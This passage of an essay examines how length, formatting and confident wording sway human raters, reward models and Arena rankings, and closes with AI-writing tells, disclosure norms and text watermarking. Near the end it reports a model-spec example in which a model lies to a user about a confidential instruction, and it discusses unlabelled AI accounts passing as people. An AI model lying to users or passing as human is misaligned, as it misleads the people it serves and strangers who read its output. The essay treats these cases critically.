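Here σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^−x), the same function as in the ordinary formula. βA and βB are the strengths of the two models. z lists the differences between their answers in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages, and γ contains a weight for each of these features. A computer estimates the strengths and weights together from all the votes. The published strengths estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

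To calculate z, LMSYS divides each difference by the two answers' total. The difference between 20 and 40 tokens (the word fragments models process) therefore counts for much more than the difference between 500 and 520. LMSYS then rescales the results so that the weights can be compared.

Length had a weight of 0.249, far above lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019). When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent advantage of lists came from their appearing in longer answers.

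An invented example shows what the correction does. Suppose model A's answers are longer than model B's by 2 units on the rescaled measure, and have more lists, headers and bold text by 1 unit each. The style term is then

2 × 0.249 + 0.031 + 0.024 + 0.019 = 0.572

If the models were equally strong, A would still win 64% of the votes, since σ(0.572) = 0.64. Now suppose A wins 60%. Without style control, A appears stronger by 0.405, because σ(0.405) = 0.60. Subtracting the style term gives 0.405 − 0.572 = −0.167, so A is now the weaker model. With equal length and formatting, it would be expected to win 46% of the votes.

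The correction moved several models a long way when LMSYS introduced it in August 2024.

| Model | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

The small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini had ranked surprisingly high, and much of their success came from style. Claude 3 Opus had lost votes mainly because of its plain formatting. Correcting for length alone moved it only to 14th place, while correcting for formatting alone moved it to 8th.

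The site later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. In 2025 Arena tried extending the correction to emojis and emotional tone. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. The extended correction lowered the rank of an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4. Willison (2025) quotes a statement in which LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

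Style control is still in use. Arena's *FAQ* gives it as one reason for choosing the Bradley–Terry model, and LMArena's published ranking code includes it. But Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the leaderboard for models with web search went back to the ordinary formula, because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 Arena added terms for two other biases it had found in some of its votes: voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when another model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation.

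Voters' taste for length and formatting seems fairly stable. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, an analysis of votes from April to July 2025, found little change in the style weights. The data company Scale AI found similar preferences among users of its own chat application, who occasionally choose between two answers mid-conversation. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) says that an answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users who vote tend to prefer long and well-formatted answers, so companies can't attribute these habits solely to paid raters' tastes.

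### Reward models compared with people

A reward model may learn these preferences and then apply them where people wouldn't. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily). For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite one answer to each of 100 questions, exaggerating the feature while changing as little else as possible. GPT-4o then rewrote the result without the exaggeration, so that both answers in a pair were rewrites. Three people chose between the two answers, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the scores of four reward models.

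On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed in more than half, which is worse than chance. Vague answers in this test made many broad claims where the alternative made a few specific ones. The models agreed with people about lists in roughly 85% of pairs. They preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often. The models preferred the longer version about 60% of the time, which matched people's choices less closely.

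Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the collection used to train all four reward models. When only one of the two answers had a list or similar structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The jargon figure is hardly larger than the preference in Juzek and Ward's experiment, yet reward models trained on such data favoured jargon much more than people did when the answers differed in little else.

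One possible reason is that jargon often accompanies expertise. A rater may choose a technical answer because it is more accurate, and the reward model may then learn to reward the terminology. In the rewritten pairs, the terminology added nothing, and people usually rejected it.

To correct the reward models, the researchers took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the answer that raters had rejected. They then trained the reward models further to score the preferred answer above the altered one, mixing in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

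| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the reward models did about as well as before on a general test. But disagreement about lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The reward models had already scored lists in line with people's preferences, so the training overcorrected. In the new examples, the added feature always appears in the worse answer, which trains a reward model to penalize the feature even where it is useful. Some of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested had been similarly overcorrected for length.

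### When people chose the shorter answer

People sometimes vote for the shorter answer, and these votes test whether a reward model does more than favor long answers. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, collected 1,000 such cases from LMArena's published votes. In each, the voter rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the chosen one and had at least as much formatting. Five reward models gave the voter's choice the higher score in only 32.8% of these pairs on average, with a range of 20.3% to 50.7%.

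The researchers kept only pairs in which the voter went against the usual preference for length, so a reward model that had learned that preference was bound to do badly. The result therefore doesn't show that the reward models are wrong two-thirds of the time in general.

Liu and colleagues then reduced the bias without retraining the reward models. In its last step, a reward model of this kind computes the score by multiplying a long list of numbers representing the answer by a list of weights. They found which patterns in those numbers accompany length, formatting, confidence and four other features, and adjusted the weights to make these patterns count for less. They limited each adjustment so that it reduced accuracy on ordinary comparisons only slightly. For a new set of answers, their program adjusts for the features that most affect the scores, without seeing which answers people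 preferred.

After the adjustments, average agreement with voters on the 1,000 pairs rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, a large improvement but still only about what random guessing would achieve. A program that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on this test, so the limit on lost accuracy is important. It prevented the researchers from simply replacing a preference for long answers with one for short answers.

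The researchers also trained two small models with the original and adjusted versions of a reward model. They used the reward model with the lowest agreement, so the effect was probably larger than usual. Qwen3-4B averaged 274 words per answer before this training, 331 after training with the original version, and 285 after training with the adjusted one. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as judge, found more unnecessary wordiness after training with the original version but almost no gain in quality (4.29 out of 10, up from 4.24). Training with the adjusted version raised the quality score to 4.53. The second model also wrote longer answers with the original version than with the adjusted one (318 words against 291), but its quality scores were almost identical (4.02 and 4.01). The reward model's bias can therefore make a model wordier without making its answers much better.

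### Whether the list was useful

A preference for lists or longer answers may not be a bias, since both often help readers. Numbered steps make instructions for installing software easier to follow, and a longer answer may include a warning that a shorter one omits. This may be why the students preferred the chatbots' more thorough forum answers.

Style control removes the correlation between style and raters' preferences, but it can't show what caused that correlation. If good models write longer answers because they explain more, the correction underrates them. LMSYS acknowledged this problem in 2024, giving the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

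Scale AI's version of the correction shows why a style weight is weak evidence of usefulness. It includes a term for loading time, and users preferred answers that took longer to appear. Scale AI suggests that users may associate the wait with deeper thought, but also says that some unmeasured factor could explain the result. The wait itself can't have helped anyone understand an answer. Likewise, neither a positive weight for lists nor a correction for them shows whether lists helped.

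The correction also uses a single weight for lists across all the votes in a ranking, so a list of ingredients and a bulleted letter of condolence receive the same adjustment. Its four features leave out most other supposed signs of AI writing, including em dashes, stock words and closing summaries, although the formula could include them. Style control changes only the ranking, so a company that trains a model on the uncorrected votes will still teach it to write longer answers.

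Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs come closer to isolating the effect of a list, since the two answers have roughly the same content. People strongly preferred the version with a list, but they might like a tidy layout without learning any more from it. To test whether the list was useful, researchers could randomly assign people to read the same answer as a list or as a paragraph, then have them carry out its instructions or answer questions about it.

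## Raters who check answers for errors: length, confidence and format

A rater may prefer an answer without checking whether it is true. Companies also pay people to check answers for errors, and these raters know that a model wrote the answers. Style can still affect whether they notice a mistake.

Polish could make raters more lenient, so that they accept more answers, right or wrong, or it could make right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. A company can correct for leniency by counting only the highest ratings as approval, but no such adjustment helps if wrong answers get the same ratings as right ones.

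### What models know and what readers can tell

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured both in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In their first experiment, 122 Americans read models' answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time.

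The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which participants never saw. For a multiple-choice question, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter relative to the other letters. For a trivia question, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true".

Their first measure, *expected calibration error*, compares confidence with accuracy. The researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a rater is 90% confident in ten answers, of which six are right, and 60% confident in ten others, of which five are right. The gaps are 0.30 and 0.10, so the calibration error is 0.20.

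The second measure, called *AUC*, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. A rater can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. If half the answers are right, a rater who says "50%" every time has no calibration error, but their ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

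The models' confidence distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, while participants scored only 0.59 to 0.60, barely better than guessing. Participants' calibration error was also much larger, mainly because they were too confident in the multiple-choice answers. People who thought they knew a subject did no better at judging GPT-3.5's answers than people who didn't. But the researchers told participants judging the trivia answers not to look anything up, and most of those judging the exam answers lacked specialist knowledge. The experiment therefore measured what people could tell from the explanation, and a rater with a search engine could find out more.

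In a second experiment, 179 new participants saw explanations of three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest version, with moderate evidence that the true difference is zero. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also reports that evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations.

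### Wording that matches the model's confidence

The same experiment varied how sure the model sounded. Explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's real confidence. Participants' confidence rose as the wording became more certain. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's real confidence. In this subset, participants were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones than those who read the models' ordinary explanations.

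This is a simulation of honest wording, because no participant saw a full set of matched explanations. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to suit the data, although they report that other cut-offs gave similar results. The improvement came from the opening phrase, which indicated the model's confidence, a better guide than the participants' own judgment. It doesn't mean that they found more flaws in the reasoning, and the phrase didn't help them give better answers. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants kept the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they changed it they were right only 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model.

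Matching wording to a model's confidence can help only if that confidence is informative. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) took a model's least confident explanations on mathematical and factual questions and rewrote them to sound uncertain. In most settings, hedging every explanation or none worked at least as well as this selective hedging, whose gains were usually tiny. Their raters were mostly AI models, which they had compared with 19 students on a small set of mathematics problems. The most likely reason for the different result is that the tested models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

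Stating confidence can also backfire. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment in which people who saw a model's stated confidence beside its answer became more confident themselves than people who saw only the answer.

### Health claims from a chatbot, an article and a forum

In a study of health information, format affected how well people distinguished true claims from false ones. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, showed 405 people in Poland four short texts, presented as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum thread. Two texts contained true claims, that warm foot baths can help to reduce a fever and that vitamin C doesn't prevent infections. The other two contained false claims, that urine therapy works and that 80%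 of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. Each participant saw one format and rated credibility from 1 to 5.

| Format | True claims | False claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum thread | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The differences are calculated from unrounded averages. Participants rated true claims as more credible than false ones in every format, but the gap was about half as large for the chatbot as for the article. Only the false claims gained credibility in the chatbot format, whereas leniency alone would have raised the ratings of the true claims too. People who often used chatbots rated the chatbot texts much as others did.

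The forum thread made the false claims seem even more credible, so the cause can't be specific to AI. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero suggest that people judge a conversation more quickly and less reflectively than an article, but they didn't test this. The formats also looked different, since the article had a photograph and sharing buttons and the forum showed a username that suggested medical expertise. The study used only two false claims, so the result could also depend on something particular to urine therapy or blood pressure.

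### Assertive wording

Researchers already suspected in 2023 that a confident tone hides mistakes. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models summarise news, describe products and write how-to guides. They used hidden instructions to make some answers cautious and others authoritative. Paid raters marked factual errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also carefully checked a sample themselves.

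| Version of the answer | Raters reported a factual error | Researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, but raters reported the fewest there. Raters reported errors a little over half as often as the researchers did in the cautious answers, and less than a tenth as often in the assertive ones.

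But the instructions changed more than the tone, since cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' percentages seem to rest on only 50 to 60 answers per version, and the researchers expected a particular result. The raters earned 60 pence per pair of answers checked. At the study's median hourly pay, that suggests about three minutes per pair, so many probably didn't look up every fact.

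Effort matters in other checking tasks too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI favourably.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating tone. They took a model's step-by-step explanations of moral judgments about situations shown in pictures, left some intact and planted one error in each of the others. They then changed only the words that express certainty, such as "might", "likely" and "definitely". Each of 800 people read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. They reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Tone made no clear difference to how much readers agreed with the judgment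 or trusted the system.

This supports Hosking and colleagues less strongly than it first appears to. The three percentages apparently include the intact explanations, because people caught about 58% of the planted errors on average. Confident wording may therefore have reduced false alarms as well as correct detections, which would again be leniency. But Park and colleagues report that the effect was largest for a real error, leaving out a necessary step, so confident wording probably hid some mistakes. The experiment also concerned moral reasoning, where readers can't look up the answer.

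Preference training can make wrong answers more convincing to evaluators, as Zhu and colleagues found with their AI raters.

### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

People who oversee models can accept a wrong answer because it is polished, or dismiss a right one because it sounds machine-made. The evidence for the first error is considerably better. In at least one experiment, people accepted false statements more readily when the wording was assertive or the format was conversational. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers of the LinkedIn posts, who didn't know that a model had been involved, also didn't penalise an idea it had invented.

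Raters also reject correct material. Park and colleagues' participants reported errors in 15.5% of the intact explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw a model's answers without explanations or sources agreed with 67.2% of the right answers and 78.2% of the wrong ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible. Neither result suggests that people rejected correct material because it sounded like a machine.

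Layout may affect how often readers report errors that aren't there. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people check a model's reasoning in six layouts. The rate of false alarms ranged from 7.7% for plain step-by-step reasoning to 20.8% for a layout that divided the problem into smaller ones. Many participants preferred the more structured layouts, and the one that divided the problem received the most votes for helping them locate errors. But only about half the participants saw a given layout without an error, so the two rates probably represent only two people and five people. The model also wrote separate text for each layout, so the wording differed too.

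When raters knew that a model wrote the answers, none of these researchers showed them two versions that differed only in dashes, stock phrases or a closing summary. The health study comes closest to testing whether such signs make people reject right answers, and its participants found true claims about as credible from ChatGPT as from an article. Hedging is a more plausible reason for rejecting right answers. In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, "I am not sure" appeared regardless of the model's real confidence, so it presumably lowered participants' confidence in many right answers as well as wrong ones.

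A single accuracy figure may not show a change in the balance between the two errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting deceptive answers and unsafe plans. Some raters worked alone, while others saw three possible answers from a model, each with a short justification. The researchers used the most common verdict of three raters on each item.

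With the model's suggestions, the raters' overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 62.5% to 61.7%. But their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items the model got wrong, while it rose by 7.3 points on items the model got right. They had become less able to correct the model's errors, and correcting errors is the main reason for having a person check the model. The researchers didn't assign the kinds of help at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. The experiment tested the effect of suggestions, not of their style.

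### Checking one claim at a time

A rater who has to approve or reject a whole answer can rely on a general impression. Hosking and colleagues saw signs of this when they included answers that the same model had written to a different question. The instructions told raters to judge each fault separately, and the fault in these answers was irrelevance, but raters also marked more of them as factually wrong than they did ordinary answers.

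Dividing an answer into claims gives the rater a smaller question with a definite answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained an AI assistant to split a sentence into its factual claims, search the web for evidence on each, quote the useful passages, and give its reasoning and a verdict. On 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model, the assistant alone judged 87.7% correctly. Human raters working without it judged 75.1% correctly individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

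People still did better than the assistant on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident. Their majority vote was correct on 71.3% of these, compared with 60.5% for the assistant. Jain and colleagues therefore gave those sentences to people and left the rest to the assistant, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. They then tested ten ways of helping the raters. Showing the assistant's verdicts, reasoning and confidence led raters to rely on it too much. Showing only the search results and quotations helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. But even this kind of help stopped improving accuracy as raters gained practice.

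Zhu and colleagues also found that checking an explanation's claims helped raters more than changing its style. They had a model rewrite explanations as numbered steps, in formal prose or in simpler language. All three styles made raters worse at judging answers to school arithmetic problems, and the effects on other questions were small or mixed. For factual questions, they then had a stronger model check each claim and added a note wherever it found a problem. This improved raters' judgments in all six combinations of model and question set. The score gave equal weight to right and wrong answers, so raters couldn't raise it just by rejecting more answers.

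Checking each claim separately doesn't reveal omissions, such as a missing warning or step. Park and colleagues' participants noticed 69% of planted contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of omissions. Raters therefore also need to consider what a complete answer would contain, preferably before reading the model's version.

### Restyled copies and planted errors

A company could test whether style affects a particular group of raters by adapting the experiment proposed earlier for a single tell. Each rater would see one of two copies of an answer that differ only in style. The company would then compare the two styles by how often raters reject wrong answers and how often they reject right ones.

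Signal detection theory combines these two rates into one measure of discrimination:

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The table gives three invented results.

| Invented result | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
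|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copy | 60% | 15% | 1.3 |
| Polished copy, raters more lenient | 45% | 8% | 1.3 |
| Polished copy, errors harder to see | 45% | 15% | 0.9 |

Raters miss the same number of errors in both polished cases, so a test that used only wrong answers couldn't distinguish the two. In the first case, raters can still tell right answers from wrong ones as well as before, so stricter instructions might be enough. In the second, they have lost some of that ability and need better evidence or more time.

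Companies can also plant errors in answers they have already verified, then mix these with unaltered answers in the raters' ordinary work. The errors have to be realistic, because a rater who passes an easy check may still miss a wrong date. When Hosking and colleagues used answers to a different question as an attention check, raters scored them below the genuine answer over 97% of the time. Yet raters recruited in much the same way missed most factual errors in assertive answers. The mix of errors matters too, because omissions were the hardest flaw to notice and also the most common when Park and colleagues examined ordinary explanations from six models.

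Once a company knows its raters' detection and false-alarm rates, it can estimate how many answers are really wrong:

share of wrong answers = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose raters catch 39.4% of omissions and wrongly flag 15.5% of sound answers, as Park and colleagues' participants did. If they flag 25% of a new batch, the formula gives a true error rate of 0.095 / 0.239, or about 40%.

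The detection rate has to come from answers in the same style as the new batch. If raters catch fewer errors in assertive text, using one rate for every model would make the most assertive model look more accurate than it is. Style control wouldn't fix this, because it adjusts preference votes, not judgments of accuracy.

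## Removing the signs: what an honest model style requires

By September 2026, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic used far fewer em dashes than human writers did, and Druck suspects that developers deliberately target such well-known signs. Some readers may feel cheated by this. Deceiving someone means, roughly, intentionally making them believe something false. A developer who removes a sign through training states nothing false, but can foresee that some readers will now mistake the model's text for human writing. Whether those readers are misled depends on how the text reaches them.

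### Who could be misled, and about what

Someone who opens ChatGPT knows that a model writes the replies, so removing dashes can't mislead them about who wrote them. But the style can still mislead them about how reliable an answer is. Raters, for example, missed most of the errors in assertively worded answers. To be honest with this user, a model's wording has to match the grounds for its claims.

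When a person sends a model's text under their own name, the recipient may wrongly believe that the sender chose the words, worked out the argument or felt the regret in an apology. The sender decides whether to mention the model, so the sender is mainly responsible for any deception. Furze (2026), in *AI;DR*, compares this to ghostwriting. Audiences have long accepted speechwriters and ghostwritten memoirs, provided the ideas and the responsibility belonged to the person named. By that standard, a scientist can have a model polish a paper without deceiving anyone about the research, but someone who sends a model's condolences after barely reading them misleads the family.

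When a model posts or writes to strangers by itself, they may think it is a person. If it runs twenty accounts, they may also think twenty people share an opinion. The ghostwriting defence fails because nobody has put their name to the text, and whoever runs the accounts is responsible for the false impression. An honest operator would say that a model is writing.

A developer might remove a phrase because it wastes readers' time or because it reveals that AI wrote the text. Either aim can produce the same sentence, but the choice of aim affects what training rewards. Training a model to pass for human would reward invented personal details, such as the husband and brothers in one of Jakesch and colleagues' AI-written profiles. Training it to write clearly would not reward such inventions, even if clearer text were also harder to recognise as AI-written.

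### The case for leaving the signs in

Some readers want AI text to stay recognisable so that they can skip it. Furze traces the slogan "ai;dr", short for "AI; didn't read", to a joke from 2024 that caught on in February 2026. That month a pseudonymous developer asked in a widely read blog post why anyone should read something its author "couldn't be bothered to write". Furze considers skipping AI text a reasonable way for readers to protect their attention. A phrase familiar from AI writing can also prompt a reader to check a claim.

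Language models' recognisable habits also help researchers. Furze cites a study of 15 million biomedical abstracts in which a surge in words like "delves" helped researchers estimate that authors had used language models on at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. They could not have made that estimate if the models had written exactly as scientists do.

But an estimate for a whole literature can't show whether AI was used in a particular abstract, and readers' judgments of single texts are weak evidence. With the LinkedIn study's likelihood ratio of about 1.9, a reader's suspicion raises the probability of AI authorship from 0.30 to only about 0.45. That might justify checking a fact, but not accusing the writer. Furze also objects that false positives from detection software fall disproportionately on non-native English writers and on autistic students with a structured way of writing.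 Readers who look for the same regularities could easily make the same error.

Anyone who wants to hide a model's involvement can remove the signs of it, and since November 2025 a one-line setting has been enough to remove ChatGPT's em dashes. The people most likely to leave the signs in don't know about them or have nothing to hide, so a reader who relies on them will catch careless users more often than dishonest ones. The signs that reader has learned may also be those of older models. Keeping the signs in a model's style would make everyone who knowingly uses a chatbot read padding for the sake of people who might receive its text from someone else.

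### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic both favour a plain style that uses lists and caveats only when they help the reader. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, and the rules below come from the version of 27 October 2025. Anthropic publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. Its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) is dated 1 September 2026.

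| Feature | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | Use formatting "judiciously" to help the user scan; answer a question directly instead of listing facts | Use lists on request or when they help with clarity, but never in refusals or personal chats |
| Padding | Avoid "uninformative or redundant text" and clichés | Every word should add something |
| Endings | Don't wrap up a conversation the user hasn't ended | After using tools, give the answer without repeating earlier text |
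| Confidence | Express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, normally in words and not percentages | Keep caveats brief; avoid "genuinely" and "honestly", which "come off as disingenuous" |

A closing summary that only repeats the answer breaks both companies' rules on padding, though neither bans closing summaries by name. OpenAI ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one, so hedging everything would be a mistake. The experiments with raters showed that uncertain wording helps only when it reflects real differences in reliability.

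Anthropic has relaxed its rule on lists. A 2025 prompt in Anthropic's *System Prompts* told Claude not to use lists in reports or explanations unless the user asked. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn From Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compares two later prompts: the one for Fable 5.0 allowed lists where they were "essential for clarity", while the one for Fable 5.1 requires only that they help. Breunig attributes this change to the need for prompts to keep up with changes in the models' quirks and the product's design. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 by 9 November 2026, the date of its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026).

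These documents state intentions, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target, not a description of how its models already behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company was still reducing teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…" in March 2026 and "bullet-heavy responses" in May. The notes also record updates to the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, which include some unspecified small edits but no described change to the style rules above.

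None of the rules in the table concerns em dashes. Several of OpenAI's model answers contain them, and so does a sample reply in Anthropic's prompt. The rules seem meant more to make answers useful than to hide that an AI wrote them.

Both companies have separate rules about admitting to being AI. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) mostly has Claude weigh considerations instead of following fixed rules, but *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a firm rule that Claude should "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know". This protects people who ask, but people scrolling past a post seldom do.

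OpenAI says its model should not mislead "the user, developer, or third parties", which would include strangers who read the model's posts, although explicit instructions can override the rule. The model may answer pleasantries naturally if that is unlikely to make the user think it is human. In one example, a user says they feel sad and asks how the model is doing. OpenAI approves of "I'm chugging along as always" and rejects a reply in which the model begins by explaining that it is a large language model without feelings. The approved reply is reasonable inside ChatGPT, where the user already knows they are talking to an AI, but from an unlabelled forum account it would suggest that a person wrote it.

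Another of OpenAI's examples concerns the word "delve", a common sign of AI writing. A company building on the model has told it never to use the word, and a user asks whether it is allowed to. The model should answer that it isn't. But if the company has marked the instruction as strictly confidential, the model may refuse to confirm it, and may even answer "no" when the user asks whether it has recently seen the instruction's opening words. OpenAI itself calls that answer a lie. A company can therefore remove a sign of AI writing and also have the model conceal the removal, which is harder to defend.

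The main objection to plain style is that it makes undisclosed AI use harder to notice. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, warn that when readers can't tell who created a text, they find it harder to judge the intent behind it and how far to trust it. Plain style probably adds to this problem, but keeping the signs would not have solved it, because readers of ordinary messages rarely suspected AI even when the signs were there.

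### Rewriting an answer about a kettle

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to descale a kettle and receives this invented answer:

> Great question! Descaling a kettle is honestly straightforward — and well worth doing. Here's what you need to know:
>
> - **Vinegar:** Half-fill the kettle with equal parts white vinegar and water.
> - **Heat:** Bring it to the boil, then leave it for an hour.
> - **Rinse:** Empty and rinse it, then boil fresh water once and pour it away.
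> - **Safety:** This method is definitely safe for every kettle.
>
> In summary, with vinegar, heat and a good rinse, your kettle will be as good as new!

A version that keeps only what helps the user might read:

> Check the manual first. Some makers advise against vinegar, and I don't know which kettle you have.
>
> 1. Half-fill the kettle with equal parts white vinegar and water.
> 2. Bring it to the boil, then leave it for an hour.
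> 3. Empty and rinse it, then boil fresh water once and pour it away.
>
> If it still smells of vinegar, repeat step 3.

The list stays because the user will follow it one step at a time, and it now has numbers because the order matters. The bold labels only repeated words from the sentences after them. The safety item wasn't a step, and because it came last, a user following the list in order would have boiled the vinegar before reading it.

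The only confident statement in the answer was "Definitely safe for every kettle," and the model had no grounds for it. The new version covers the limits of the model's knowledge and what the user can do about them. The instructions contain no hedges, because "you may wish to rinse" would make a necessary step sound optional.

The summary repeated three steps that were still on the screen and added a promise about the result. The new last line covers something that might go wrong. A summary would be worth keeping in a comparison of ten kettles, where a reader could lose track of which one the model recommended. The dash disappeared because its sentence was cut, and there would be no reason to remove a dash from a useful sentence.

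The user knows that a model wrote both versions, so the rewrite doesn't deceive them. If they post the second version on a household-tips page under their own name, readers may assume the user has descaled a kettle this way, as they might well have with the first version. The user can correct this by trying the method or by saying where it came from.

### When readers think a writer should say so

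Writers and readers don't always agree on when writers need to disclose AI use. Fang and colleagues asked 727 Americans to imagine reading or writing an AI-assisted text, such as a cover letter, a tutorial or a story. The researchers varied how the writer had used AI and asked participants whether the writer needed to disclose it.

Readers' odds of answering yes were about 3.5 times as high when the writer had let the AI take the lead as when the writer had steered it towards a clear goal. They were 2.6 times as high when the writer had used the AI's text almost unchanged, and about twice as high when the writer couldn't have produced comparable work alone. Neither the purpose of the text nor the writer's effort made a significant difference, although readers in other studies complained of laziness when they learned that AI had written something. People may think less of a lazy writer without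 believing that laziness creates a duty to disclose.

Fang and colleagues report that writers had 79.7% lower odds than readers of thinking disclosure necessary. That figure applies only when the writer needed the AI, made little effort and let it lead, but used its text only indirectly. Averaged over all combinations of circumstances in the study, the published coefficients imply that writers' odds were about half of readers'. If the writer in the first case had instead steered the AI closely, the gap would almost disappear. Writers and readers therefore disagree mainly about text that the writer let the AI direct, which is also where readers most want disclosure.

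The study used imagined situations, and people with a real cover letter to send may be less willing to disclose that they used AI, especially if they know about the disclosure penalty. The study still shows why stylistic signs are a poor substitute for disclosure. Readers care who led the work and how much of the AI's text remains, and they can't learn either from a dash or a stock phrase.

### Labels, watermarks and Article 50

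A label can give this information in a sentence, such as "I wrote the argument and ChatGPT corrected my English". Anyone can read the label, but its accuracy depends on the writer's honesty.

A watermark doesn't need the writer's cooperation. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before each new word, and the program makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green one. (Strictly, it works on tokens, which may be parts of words.) The division keeps changing, so readers notice nothing. Someone with the key can count the green words and calculate

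z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of words, G the number of green ones and γ the share expected by chance. Suppose γ is 0.5 and a 200-word text has 130 green words. Then z is 30 / 7.07, or 4.2, which fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would reach. If someone rewrites the text until only 112 words are green, z falls to 1.7. About one unmarked text in twenty would score that high, so the mark no longer proves much.

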